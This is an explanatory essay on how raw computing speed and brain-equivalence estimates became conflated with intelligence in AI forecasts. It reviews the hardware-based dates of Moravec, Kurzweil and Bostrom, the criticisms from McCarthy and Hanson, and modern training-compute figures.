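# How raw computing speed became conflated with intelligence in public AI forecasts

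## What computing speed measures and how forecasts use it

Since the 1970s, researchers and writers have tried to predict when human-level artificial intelligence will arrive from the speed of computers. They estimate how many operations per second would do the work of a human brain, work out when a machine of that speed will be affordable, and expect human-level AI at about that time. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early forecasts of this kind. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s.

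Others have used different quantities in the same way. Newspapers have compared supercomputers with brains. Commentators have predicted the future of AI from the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Legislators have written rules that apply to models trained with at least a certain amount of arithmetic. All these numbers measure something real about machines, but inferring intelligence from them requires further assumptions, which the people who quote the numbers seldom state.

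### Operations, speeds and totals

The usual unit is the floating point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures the amount of work done, and FLOP/s (operations per second) measures speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. The press often writes "FLOPS" for either. Specialists also confuse the terms, and *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide for people who train models, warns that this can cause tenfold errors. Multiplying speed by running time gives the total work, so a machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s (10^15 operations per second) for a day does about 10^20 FLOP.

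Chips do real work at well below the peak speed that manufacturers quote. They sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and memory has not sped up as quickly as arithmetic. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests assuming that chips run at about 30% of peak speed when training large language models.

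Speed is incomplete even as a description of hardware. A computer also has to store information and move it fast enough, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith pointed out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. As Carlsmith understood it, FLOP/s is often not the bottleneck in AI or brain modelling. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the memory to store the strengths of all the connections, about 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Recent industry totals also show a gap between arithmetic and useful work. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the year's growth in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

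### Running a model and training it

A modern AI model is a network with many parameters, which are values adjusted during training. The amount of computation needed to train a model (training compute) is very different from the amount needed to run it (inference compute).

Take a small language model with one billion parameters. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, running it costs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so 2 billion FLOP per token. An answer of 500 tokens costs 10^12 FLOP. In training, the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If the developer trains the model on 20 billion tokens, the total is

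6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP,

or 120 million times the cost of the answer.

An Nvidia V100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s. Running at 30% of that peak, it would take about a thirtieth of a second to produce the answer and 46 days to do the training. An estimate based on peak speed would have put the training at two weeks. Because the chip's speed is the same for both jobs, you can't tell from it alone whether you could make the model or only use it.

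A single answer takes little compute, but a popular model gives many. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from an early figure by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Each token takes three times as much compute in training as in use, so training on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as processing 30 trillion tokens in use. By this estimate, a year of use takes about as much compute as training.

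### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Researchers also keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less training compute, several times less each year by most estimates. This is usually called algorithmic progress, which is slightly misleading because most of the saving may come from better training data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

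Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation and the efficiency of the method. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a level that used to take 10^25, it is ten times as efficient. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP with the new method therefore has 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, measured in the old method's terms. A forecaster then has two quantities to extrapolate. Epoch AI's forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach interactive model*, separates "physical FLOP", which depends on investment and hardware prices, from "effective FLOP", which also includes the improvement in methods.

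The multiplier varies with scale, though, because many innovations help large training runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A figure for effective compute therefore holds only near the scale where researchers measured the gain, and only for the abilities they tested.

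### The argument behind hardware-equivalence forecasts

Forecasts that date human-level AI by the speed of hardware differ in their numbers, but they share one line of reasoning:

1. Estimate how many operations per second the human brain performs, or how many would be enough to do what it does.
2. Extrapolate the falling price of computing.
3. Find the date when that many operations per second will cost no more than some chosen sum.
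4. Call it the date of human-level AI.

In *How AI timelines are estimated*, Grace (2015) gathered the analyses of AI timelines she could find and classed about half as extrapolations of hardware, usually to something like human equivalence. As she outlines the method, forecasters then guess how long the software will take once the hardware exists. Their forecasts therefore depend on more than hardware, since chip prices don't help with that guess.

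The arithmetic is short. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), from the research project that also published Grace's article, has it as

T = log(H / C) / log(R).

T is the number of years until C reaches H. H is the speed per dollar a machine needs to match a brain at the cost of a human worker, C is the speed per dollar that hardware offers today, and R is the factor by which C grows each year. AI Impacts used 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain and $100 an hour for a human worker, which comes to about $2.6 million over a computer's three-year life. Dividing the brain's speed by that cost gives an H of 4 to 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 offered 0.3 to 30 billion, and R was between 1.16 and 1.78. These ranges put the date when C reaches H anywhere from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future.

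That range is wide, but the inputs varied much more, because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the computing power required. At these growth rates, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only 4 to 16 years, so even a badly wrong estimate can give a date within a working lifetime. The choice of hardware price also shifts the date. Grace observed that forecasters tend to use the year when brain-equivalent hardware will cost $1,000, although somebody would surely build human-level AI at $1 million, and she estimated the difference at about fifteen years.

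AI Impacts estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, but said this hardware would amount to human-level AI only with software that used it as efficiently as the brain does.

### What has to be true

The date when computing speed reaches the estimate for the brain is the date of human-level AI only if the estimate is right, speed is the limiting factor, the software is ready when the hardware is, and the computation needed to run the system matters more than the computation needed to train it.

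The brain estimate is uncertain because nobody knows which brain activity counts as computing. Many authors multiply the number of synapses, the junctions between neurons, by how often signals cross them. Carlsmith found that such estimates ranged from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, in units that were not always comparable. Because these estimates all use the same approach, they could all be wrong for the same reason. He also thinks the "FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" is unclear until someone specifies the equivalence. It could mean enough speed to do the same tasks by any method, by methods like the brain's, or by methods that engineers have a realistic chance of finding.

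Moravec defended the premise about speed openly. He called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the circumstances of the time, and argued that AI programs improved about as fast as researchers got better machines. Grace objected that hardware and software can substitute for each other. In her example from the board game Go, the stronger program MoGo, with enough hardware for 64 simulations, matched the weaker program FatMan, with enough hardware for 1,024. Computers also reached human level at chess long before they had hardware to match a brain. Human-level AI might then need far more computing than the brain does, or far less. Grace allowed that the premise could still hold if saving a little hardware takes a great deal of clever programming, because very different designs would then all need roughly the brain's speed. She had partial data for chess and Go and knew of none for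 anything else, so the question remained open.

In a post two months later, Grace (2015) considered the possibility that the brain uses simple algorithmic ideas. The software might then come easily, and human-level AI could follow as soon as a big project could afford the hardware. The founders of the field had expected software to be the main obstacle. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which requested funds for a workshop, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) granted that existing computers might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions. But they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity", because people could not yet write programs that made full use of the machines they had. They had hardware expertise in the group, since Nathaniel Rochester, one of the four who wrote the proposal, had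 worked on the design of IBM's 701 computer.

Machine learning has since blurred the Dartmouth proposal's distinction between machine capacity and the programs that use it. Nobody writes the program inside a modern model line by line. Carlsmith describes training as turning computation, data and other resources into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make. Machine capacity therefore mattered more than the proposal allowed, but as a means of producing the program, which comparisons of running speed don't account for.

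This is also why the premise about the computation needed to run a system is weak. A brain estimate in FLOP/s covers running a finished system, not training it. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train. A computer just fast enough to classify one picture per second would have needed some 32 years to train the network. If a similar ratio held for human-level AI, hardware could reach the brain's speed decades before training became feasible. A brain estimate can still help forecast the computation needed for training, since training a model consists largely of running it over and over, but it is then only one of several inputs that determine the forecast date.

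### Why speed attracts forecasters

The alternatives are harder to measure. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, become less useful as models approach full marks, so few of them cover more than several years. Software quality has no standard measure. Arithmetic, by contrast, means much the same thing on a machine from 1975 as on one from 2025, and its growth follows a regular trend. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the training compute of leading models rose 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a narrow 90% confidence interval of 4.9 to 5.7. Compute also has practical advantages for regulators. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, criticizes compute-based rules but acknowledges that developers decide roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, that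 auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that it allows comparison between companies.

Compute is decent evidence of capability. If two models come from the same year and use similar methods, the one trained with a hundred times as much compute is probably more capable. But it is a mistake to treat compute as capability itself and ignore everything else. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built its reasoning model o1 on the earlier GPT-4o, with additional training that probably took less than a tenth of the original compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Part of the gain came from letting the model work longer on each answer, which a count of training FLOP doesn't include.

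A newer case comes from Anthropic. In December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He said outsiders had generally overestimated the amount. Someone who equated compute with capability would have ranked those models too low, or overestimated their training compute based on what they could do. McCandlish still called computing resources an important foundation of AI research and development.

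## Hans Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec came to the question through robot vision in the early 1970s, when he was working on programs that judged depth from pairs of images. His computer, a PDP-10, executed about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), far too few to do this in real time. Matching a whole nervous system would clearly take much more, and he spent the next three decades revising his estimate of how much. He described these revisions in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

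### From the retina to the whole brain

His best-known estimate, in the 1998 paper, starts with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood it better than most of the nervous system, and they had already written robot vision programs that did similar work. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, each of which signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec assumed that it processes about ten such images per second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes

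100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec based the figure of 100 instructions on experience. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he calculated that a carefully hand-coded filter would take 160 seconds to process a million-pixel picture on a PDP-10, or 160 instructions per pixel at 1 MIPS.

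The factor of 100,000 is much less secure. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by Robin Hanson and others, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a flat, highly optimized structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He added that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons would give 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might therefore be too small, but by this arithmetic it is too large. Sandberg also made an estimate by counting the signals that pass between columns of cells in the cortex, and got 10^10 MIPS. His two estimates differ by a factor of at least 1,000, and Moravec's figure lies between them.

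Moravec defended using volume, rather than neuron count, to scale up from the retina to the whole brain. Two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize the computation in each cubic centimetre, however many cells that took. He admitted that the retina was atypical and that he would have used another structure if he had known of a convincing computer equivalent. His estimate could be too high if evolution packed the retina unusually densely because vision matters so much, or too low if the need to keep it thin and transparent limited its density.

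Moravec's method has one advantage over counting neurons or synapses. When a commentator, Paul Hughes, suggested that structures inside each neuron might also compute, Moravec could reply that he had started from what the retina as a whole achieves, including anything those structures contribute. That reply holds only if the retina does nothing beyond edge and motion detection, which Carlsmith later doubted. For the rest of the brain, nobody had a program that did the same job, so Moravec had no second conversion factor to compare with the first. His figure of 10^14 is a reasonable guess that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction.

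Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second assumes very efficient software. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows 1,000 instructions per second for each, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He had in mind programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and nobody had written those for most of the brain.

### Deep Blue as a check

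Moravec also drew a comparison from chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second on 256 special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's speed, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. Because Deep Blue and Kasparov were so nearly equal at chess, he took the comparison as support for the retina calculation.

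This is a weak check, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec's estimate from the 1980s would have put it at about a third, and Sandberg's higher figure would have put it at about 1/3,000. Either figure would have been easy to call plausible too.

The ratio also depends on how Deep Blue's program worked. John McCarthy, who advised Moravec at Stanford and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, thought that chess programs used so much computation because their designers didn't understand how people play. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he expected human-level chess programs to need far less. If a better program matched Deep Blue's play with a hundredth of the computation, Kasparov's supposed efficiency would fall to 1/3,000 without any change in how he played.

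Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, built on the chess figure in a comment on the paper. He guessed that less than $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips would give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power without restricting it to chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed and the rest was "merely" programming.

### The estimates and dates he gave

In his 2004 account, Moravec described three estimates of the brain's computing power. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach this in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade no such programme was in sight, and he expected a supercomputer of that power in about twenty years if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did. In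 the mid-1980s he made a more careful estimate by starting from the known functions of the retina and scaling up by neuron count. This gave 10^13, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. Computing costs had also begun to fall faster, so he now expected a $1,000 machine to reach the higher figure by about 2030.

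His texts from the time include a bolder forecast, which failed completely and which he left out in 2004. In the 1976 essay, he expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. A million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million small computers, "putting human equivalence within reach" by about 1986. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he still hoped for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

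Critics usually cite a different date, 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, used it in an argument against Ajeya Cotra's later forecast. The date comes from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), which said that if the trend continued, $10 million supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers would do so by 2030. The 1998 paper has the same two steps but uses a higher brain estimate, 10^14 operations per second. The largest supercomputers were then within a factor of a hundred of that speed, and Moravec expected their successors to be more than powerful enough a decade later, with home computers following before 2030.

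Moravec's 2010 date was for supercomputer hardware. He didn't think anyone would use such machines to imitate a person, and he expected intelligent machines later. According to a review of *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books, he expected robots with "human equivalence" in forty years, or about 2028. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he predicted robots that reason for 2030 to 2040. In the 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with the abilities of a lizard by 2010 and of a human by 2040. His earliest date for AI from these years is in the discussion of the 1998 paper, where he wrote of working "patiently towards AI around 2020".

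| Year of forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Date for the hardware | Date for human-level machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | about 10^12 | about 1986, for $1 million | perhaps the 1980s |
| 1988 | 10^13 | before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 | about 2028 |
| 1991 | 10^13 | before about 2040 | 2030–2040 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | about 2008 in supercomputers, before 2030 in home computers | around 2020 |
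| 1999 | 10^14 | about 2030–2040 in personal computers | 2040 |

Moravec is partly to blame for the confusion. The title of his 1998 paper is about hardware, but in the text he defends the expectation of "fully intelligent machines in a few decades" and gives no separate estimate of how long the software will take.

His hardware forecasts from 1988 onwards were good. In 2004 he could point to a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that cost about $6 million and ran at more than 10^13 operations per second, well ahead of his date for a $10 million machine. His forecast for home computers, "before 2030", left room for slower progress. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), personal computers had passed 100 MIPS by 1997, so they still had to become a million times faster, which takes about twenty doublings. At the pace he saw then, one doubling a year, they would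 have got there by 2017, and the forecast allowed for 18 months per doubling. Progress did slow, and the growth rates that AI Impacts used in 2017 imply doubling times of 14 months to almost five years. Nevertheless, Nvidia's 2017 V100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s, and consumer graphics cards have since reached that speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

Computer memory grew more slowly than processing speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, a total of 100 million megabytes, and expected computers to keep their usual ratio of about one megabyte per MIPS. A home computer with a few tens of gigabytes has thousands of times less memory than he thought a brain needed.

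### McCarthy's objection

McCarthy thought Moravec was worrying about a shortage of computing power when the real shortage was of ideas. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. Without better ideas, even a billion times more processing power might not be enough, and Moravec was asking for only a million times more.

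McCarthy also used Moravec's own numbers to argue against him. Moravec had estimated that human vision applies about a thousand simple operations to each image. At 160 seconds per operation, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to process one picture. A newer model, the KL-10, would need only about nine hours. McCarthy noted that Moravec had already used several times the two days of computer time, and argued that if Moravec knew a brute-force solution to vision, he should be able to demonstrate it at this slower speed.

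The objection works well against the 1976 essay's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false", but less well against the case for faster machines. Someone who already has the right program can wait nine hours for the result, but someone still looking for the program gets only two or three attempts a day. Moravec had argued in the essay that more power would let researchers compare impractical schemes by experiment and improve them from the results. He compared this to the development of aircraft, writing that "with enough power anything will fly" and that engineers refined the aerodynamics most effectively after they had flown some bad aeroplanes.

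McCarthy and Moravec disagreed less than it seems, because McCarthy was discussing whether a sufficient program for existing computers could exist, and Moravec how people would find one. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase. In 2007 he still believed that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Nobody has found such a program, but that doesn't prove there isn't one. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec allowed that the hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

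### Hanson and the pace of AI

As evidence that a lack of computing speed had held AI back, Moravec pointed to what he called the big freeze. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to an AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS. Computing became cheaper, but each research group also had less to spend on it, going from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Chess programmers, by contrast, had supercomputers or specialized machines throughout the freeze, and their programs kept improving. After 1990, the power available to each AI program doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognize speech and drive long distances.

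The economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer mattered for Moravec's argument. If it was the typical researcher's, then firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest should speed up AI. If it was the fastest one available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that its speed hadn't increased either. Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of processors, before 1990.

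Moravec replied that he had tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 MIPS from the computer on his desk, because the processors communicated too slowly. He calculated that firing people and giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would gain about seven years, but the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic the survivors would still be better off. Moravec then limited his claim to the circumstances of the time and acknowledged that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got 100 teraops.

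Four days later Moravec added a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with one workstation each would then succeed in year 20. Firing half of them and doubling the computing of the rest would bring the date forward to year 19. Ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each would have enough computing power in year 14, but he didn't believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

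That last step amounts to conceding much of Hanson's point, because the number of attempts now matters as well as the speed. Hanson replied that the model still lacked a "production function", a formula for the number of successful attempts from a given mix of people and machines. He noted that if a larger workforce brought no loss of efficiency, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of researchers when the hardware became cheap enough.

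Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought speed was the limit there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was the program's knowledge, and progress on chess is little evidence of progress on those. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, brought up the "5th generation" AI project, which achieved little although its backers had advertised how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform. The freeze is therefore decent evidence that slow computers held back perception and game playing, but it doesn't establish that AI in general improves at the pace of hardware.

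### What deep learning bore out

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, has supported Moravec on several points. He predicted that learning would replace hand-written rules as computers got faster. His example was programs that read printed text. When computers ran at 10 MIPS, these programs used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers had passed 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Neural networks have since brought the same change to vision, speech and language, including many of the problems that Hanson's researchers thought were held back by a lack of knowledge. The networks acquired much of that knowledge through training, which takes a great deal of computation.

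Moravec also described a split between training and use. Factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, would process large training sets, and the makers would copy the results into many robots. If the robot's computer runs at 10^14 operations per second, the factory computer would do about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is about a thirtieth of 10^26, the figure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

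But Moravec didn't use this insight when he chose his dates. He dismissed tying up a $20 million supercomputer "to develop one ersatz-human" when people were cheaper, so he based his dates on a $1,000 machine. If the result of training can be copied, the supercomputer can produce as many ersatz humans as there are machines to run them, and spending far more than $20 million can make sense. Another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody would invest in a large machine for AI. Moravec replied that it would take at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people saw a need. Companies now spend such sums, which is one reason training compute has grown much faster than hardware prices have fallen.

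Moravec was also wrong about the method. In 1991 he listed neural nets and massive parallelism among the fads of the previous decade, and in 1998 he still thought more specialized designs were much better for robots. Today's systems are neural networks running on massively parallel chips. Faster machines helped AI as he predicted, but making use of them required a method he had rejected.

Moravec also expected robots to master perception and movement first, and human-level reasoning to be built on those skills. Robot vacuum cleaners arrived roughly as he predicted, but the general-purpose household robots he hoped for by 2010 did not, and programs trained on text learned to hold a conversation before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen. Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that it would count against his view if robots still lacked some skills once they had enough computer power to match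 the whole brain. By his figure of 10^14, they have had enough for years. But they could lack those skills because the figure is too low or because they need more training, so his test can't settle whether speed was ever the main obstacle.

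## Ray Kurzweil's price curve and his dates for machine intelligence

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known public forecast of this kind. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's computing speed by about 2020. He expected human-level intelligence later, in 2029. He argued for the two dates separately, but some of the coverage conflated them.

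### From a brain estimate to a price curve

Kurzweil started from the connections between neurons. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's. He called it "conservatively high" and noted that other estimates were 10 to 1,000 times lower. To project the price, he started with neural-network chips that cost $2,000 in 1997 and processed about 2 billion connections per second. If their speed doubled every year, 23 doublings would bring it to roughly 2 × 10^16 in 2020. He expected ordinary personal computers to reach that speed in 2025, because general-purpose processors are an expensive way to do such repetitive arithmetic. He expected supercomputers to reach it around 2010.

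In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil lowered the estimate to 10^16 calculations per second. Like Moravec, he now preferred to start from programs that reproduced what a known part of the brain does. Besides the retina, he used a model of hearing by the engineer Lloyd Watts, which needed about 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions that do this hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10^14. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, scaled up to the whole brain, gave 10^15. Kurzweil chose 10^16 to allow a margin. He thought that copying a particular person's mind might require simulating each neuron in detail, which would take 10^19.

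He took the agreement between these estimates as evidence for all of them. One of the three regions handles seeing, another handles hearing, and the third mainly coordinates movement. Researchers had working programs for these regions because they understood them unusually well. Nobody had a comparable program for language or planning, so the estimates could agree and still be wrong about most of the cortex.

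His price curve rests on more data. For the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the 1990s. Steady exponential growth would make a straight line on his chart, but his points curved upwards. He fitted them with a formula, which also appears in an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). In simplified form, it is

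S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11),

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. It gives 2.5 billion for 2000 and about 10^16 for 2023. By then, speed per dollar should double every 11 months.

Kurzweil also explained the curve by assuming that computing power, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Then dW/dt is proportional to W, and both V and W grow exponentially. If the money spent on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises, and W becomes an exponential of an exponential. This is a reasonable account of feedback, but nobody has a measure of W, so the model can't independently confirm the curve, and the list of machines is the only evidence for continued acceleration.

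The unit on Kurzweil's curve also changes in 2000. In the 2001 essay, he noted that his values from that year onwards assume neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimated that this difference equals about six years of progress on the curve.

| Text | Brain estimate (calculations per second) | $1,000 buys one brain | $1,000 buys all human brains |
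|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 book | 2 × 10^16 | about 2020 | after 2048 |
| 2001 essay | 2 × 10^16 | 2023 by the formula, about 2020 in the text | 2049 |
| 2005 book | 10^16 | 2025 from the chart, 2023 by the formula, about 2020 in the text | 2049 |

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil moved the date up from 2025 to 2020 by assuming that people would use specialized chips and borrow idle computers over the internet. The chips were a good guess, since AI now runs on them, but borrowed computers don't belong in a calculation of what $1,000 buys.

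Kurzweil thought his dates were safe even if his estimate of the brain's computing power was badly wrong. If the brain needed a thousand times more computation, he wrote, the delay would be only about eight years, and if it needed a billion times more, about 21 years. These figures hold only if growth keeps accelerating. At the growth rates AI Impacts used in 2017, a thousandfold increase would take 12 to 47 years.

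### A separate argument for the software

Kurzweil didn't think fast hardware alone would be intelligent. In the 2001 essay, he called the brain's computing capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and said the organization and content of the software were also critical. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he described the hardware forecast as widely accepted and the software as the controversial part. In the 2005 book, he expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware. Kurzweil's publisher traces the 2029 date for human-level intelligence to his books of 1999 and 2005.

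Kurzweil preferred to get the software by copying the brain. Researchers would first freeze a brain, cut it into very thin slices and record every neuron and connection. By about 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and scan it from inside. Engineers would then work out the method each region uses and write a program that does the same thing more efficiently.

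Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that reverse-engineering the brain was manageable. The genome holds only about a billion bytes, much of it redundant, so he put the brain's initial design at about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. He attributed everything else in an adult brain to experience. He also cited Watts's model of hearing as proof that engineers could turn biological data into working software soon after the data became available.

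The genome argument shows that the starting design could be compact, but not that anyone could work it out, since a short program can be very hard to understand. It also leaves out the resources needed to provide the experience, which Kurzweil himself thought increased the brain's complexity more than ten million times. He dated the software much as he had dated the hardware, by expecting scanners to improve exponentially until they could record enough detail. He was using scanner resolution as a proxy for understanding, as he had used calculations per second as a proxy for intelligence. Even with a complete wiring diagram, people would still have to discover what the wiring does.

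### How the dates ran together

On 11 March 1999, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* said that it would be possible to scan the entire human brain by 2020 to 2025, then immediately described the $1,000 computer that would match the brain's processing power. A reader could easily conclude that the computer and a mind to run on it would arrive together. Later, the article quoted Kurzweil's date of 2029 for scanning a brain in full detail and recreating its processes in a computer, but did not explain why the dates differed.

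The newspaper also gave the brain's speed as "about 20 billion calculations per second". Kurzweil's figure was 20 million billion, a million times more. By his account, $2,000 worth of chips could do 2 billion in 1997, so at one doubling a year they would have reached the newspaper's figure by about 2001. Neither the writer nor the editors seem to have noticed the error, which suggests that people found the number impressive but learned little from it.

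The publicity for the 1999 book was no more careful. According to the blurb for *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, computers would exceed the brain's memory and computational ability by 2020, "with human attributes not far behind". This wording plays down the decade Kurzweil allowed for software. Some press coverage was more careful. The timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* lists a $1,000 computer with 10^16 calculations per second for 2020, a simulation of the whole brain for 2025 and machine intelligence that matches human intelligence "in range and subtlety" for 2030.

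Kurzweil's own terms added to the confusion. He called 2 × 10^16 calculations per second "one Human Brain capability" and ten billion times that "one Human Race capability". He wrote that a personal computer would be able to simulate "the brain power of a small village" by 2030. These phrases make amounts of arithmetic sound like amounts of thought, and a reader has to remember the software chapter to keep the two apart.

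### Bostrom's wider range

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case at about the same time but was more explicit about his uncertainty. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) put the computation needed for human-level intelligence at 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. The lower figure is Moravec's. For the upper one, Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and treated each bit as one operation. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17.

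He thought the truth could well be near the bottom of the range, because the brain contains a lot of redundancy. Groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so a program might replace a thousand neurons with something much simpler. But he recognized that engineers might have to study a complete simulated brain before they could write such efficient replacements, in which case they would need the larger computer first. Hardware that meets the low estimate would then be sufficient only after somebody had already built human-level AI.

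Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and projected that the best machines would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access. He didn't trust Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, for more than about fifteen years ahead, whereas Kurzweil extended his projections to 2099.

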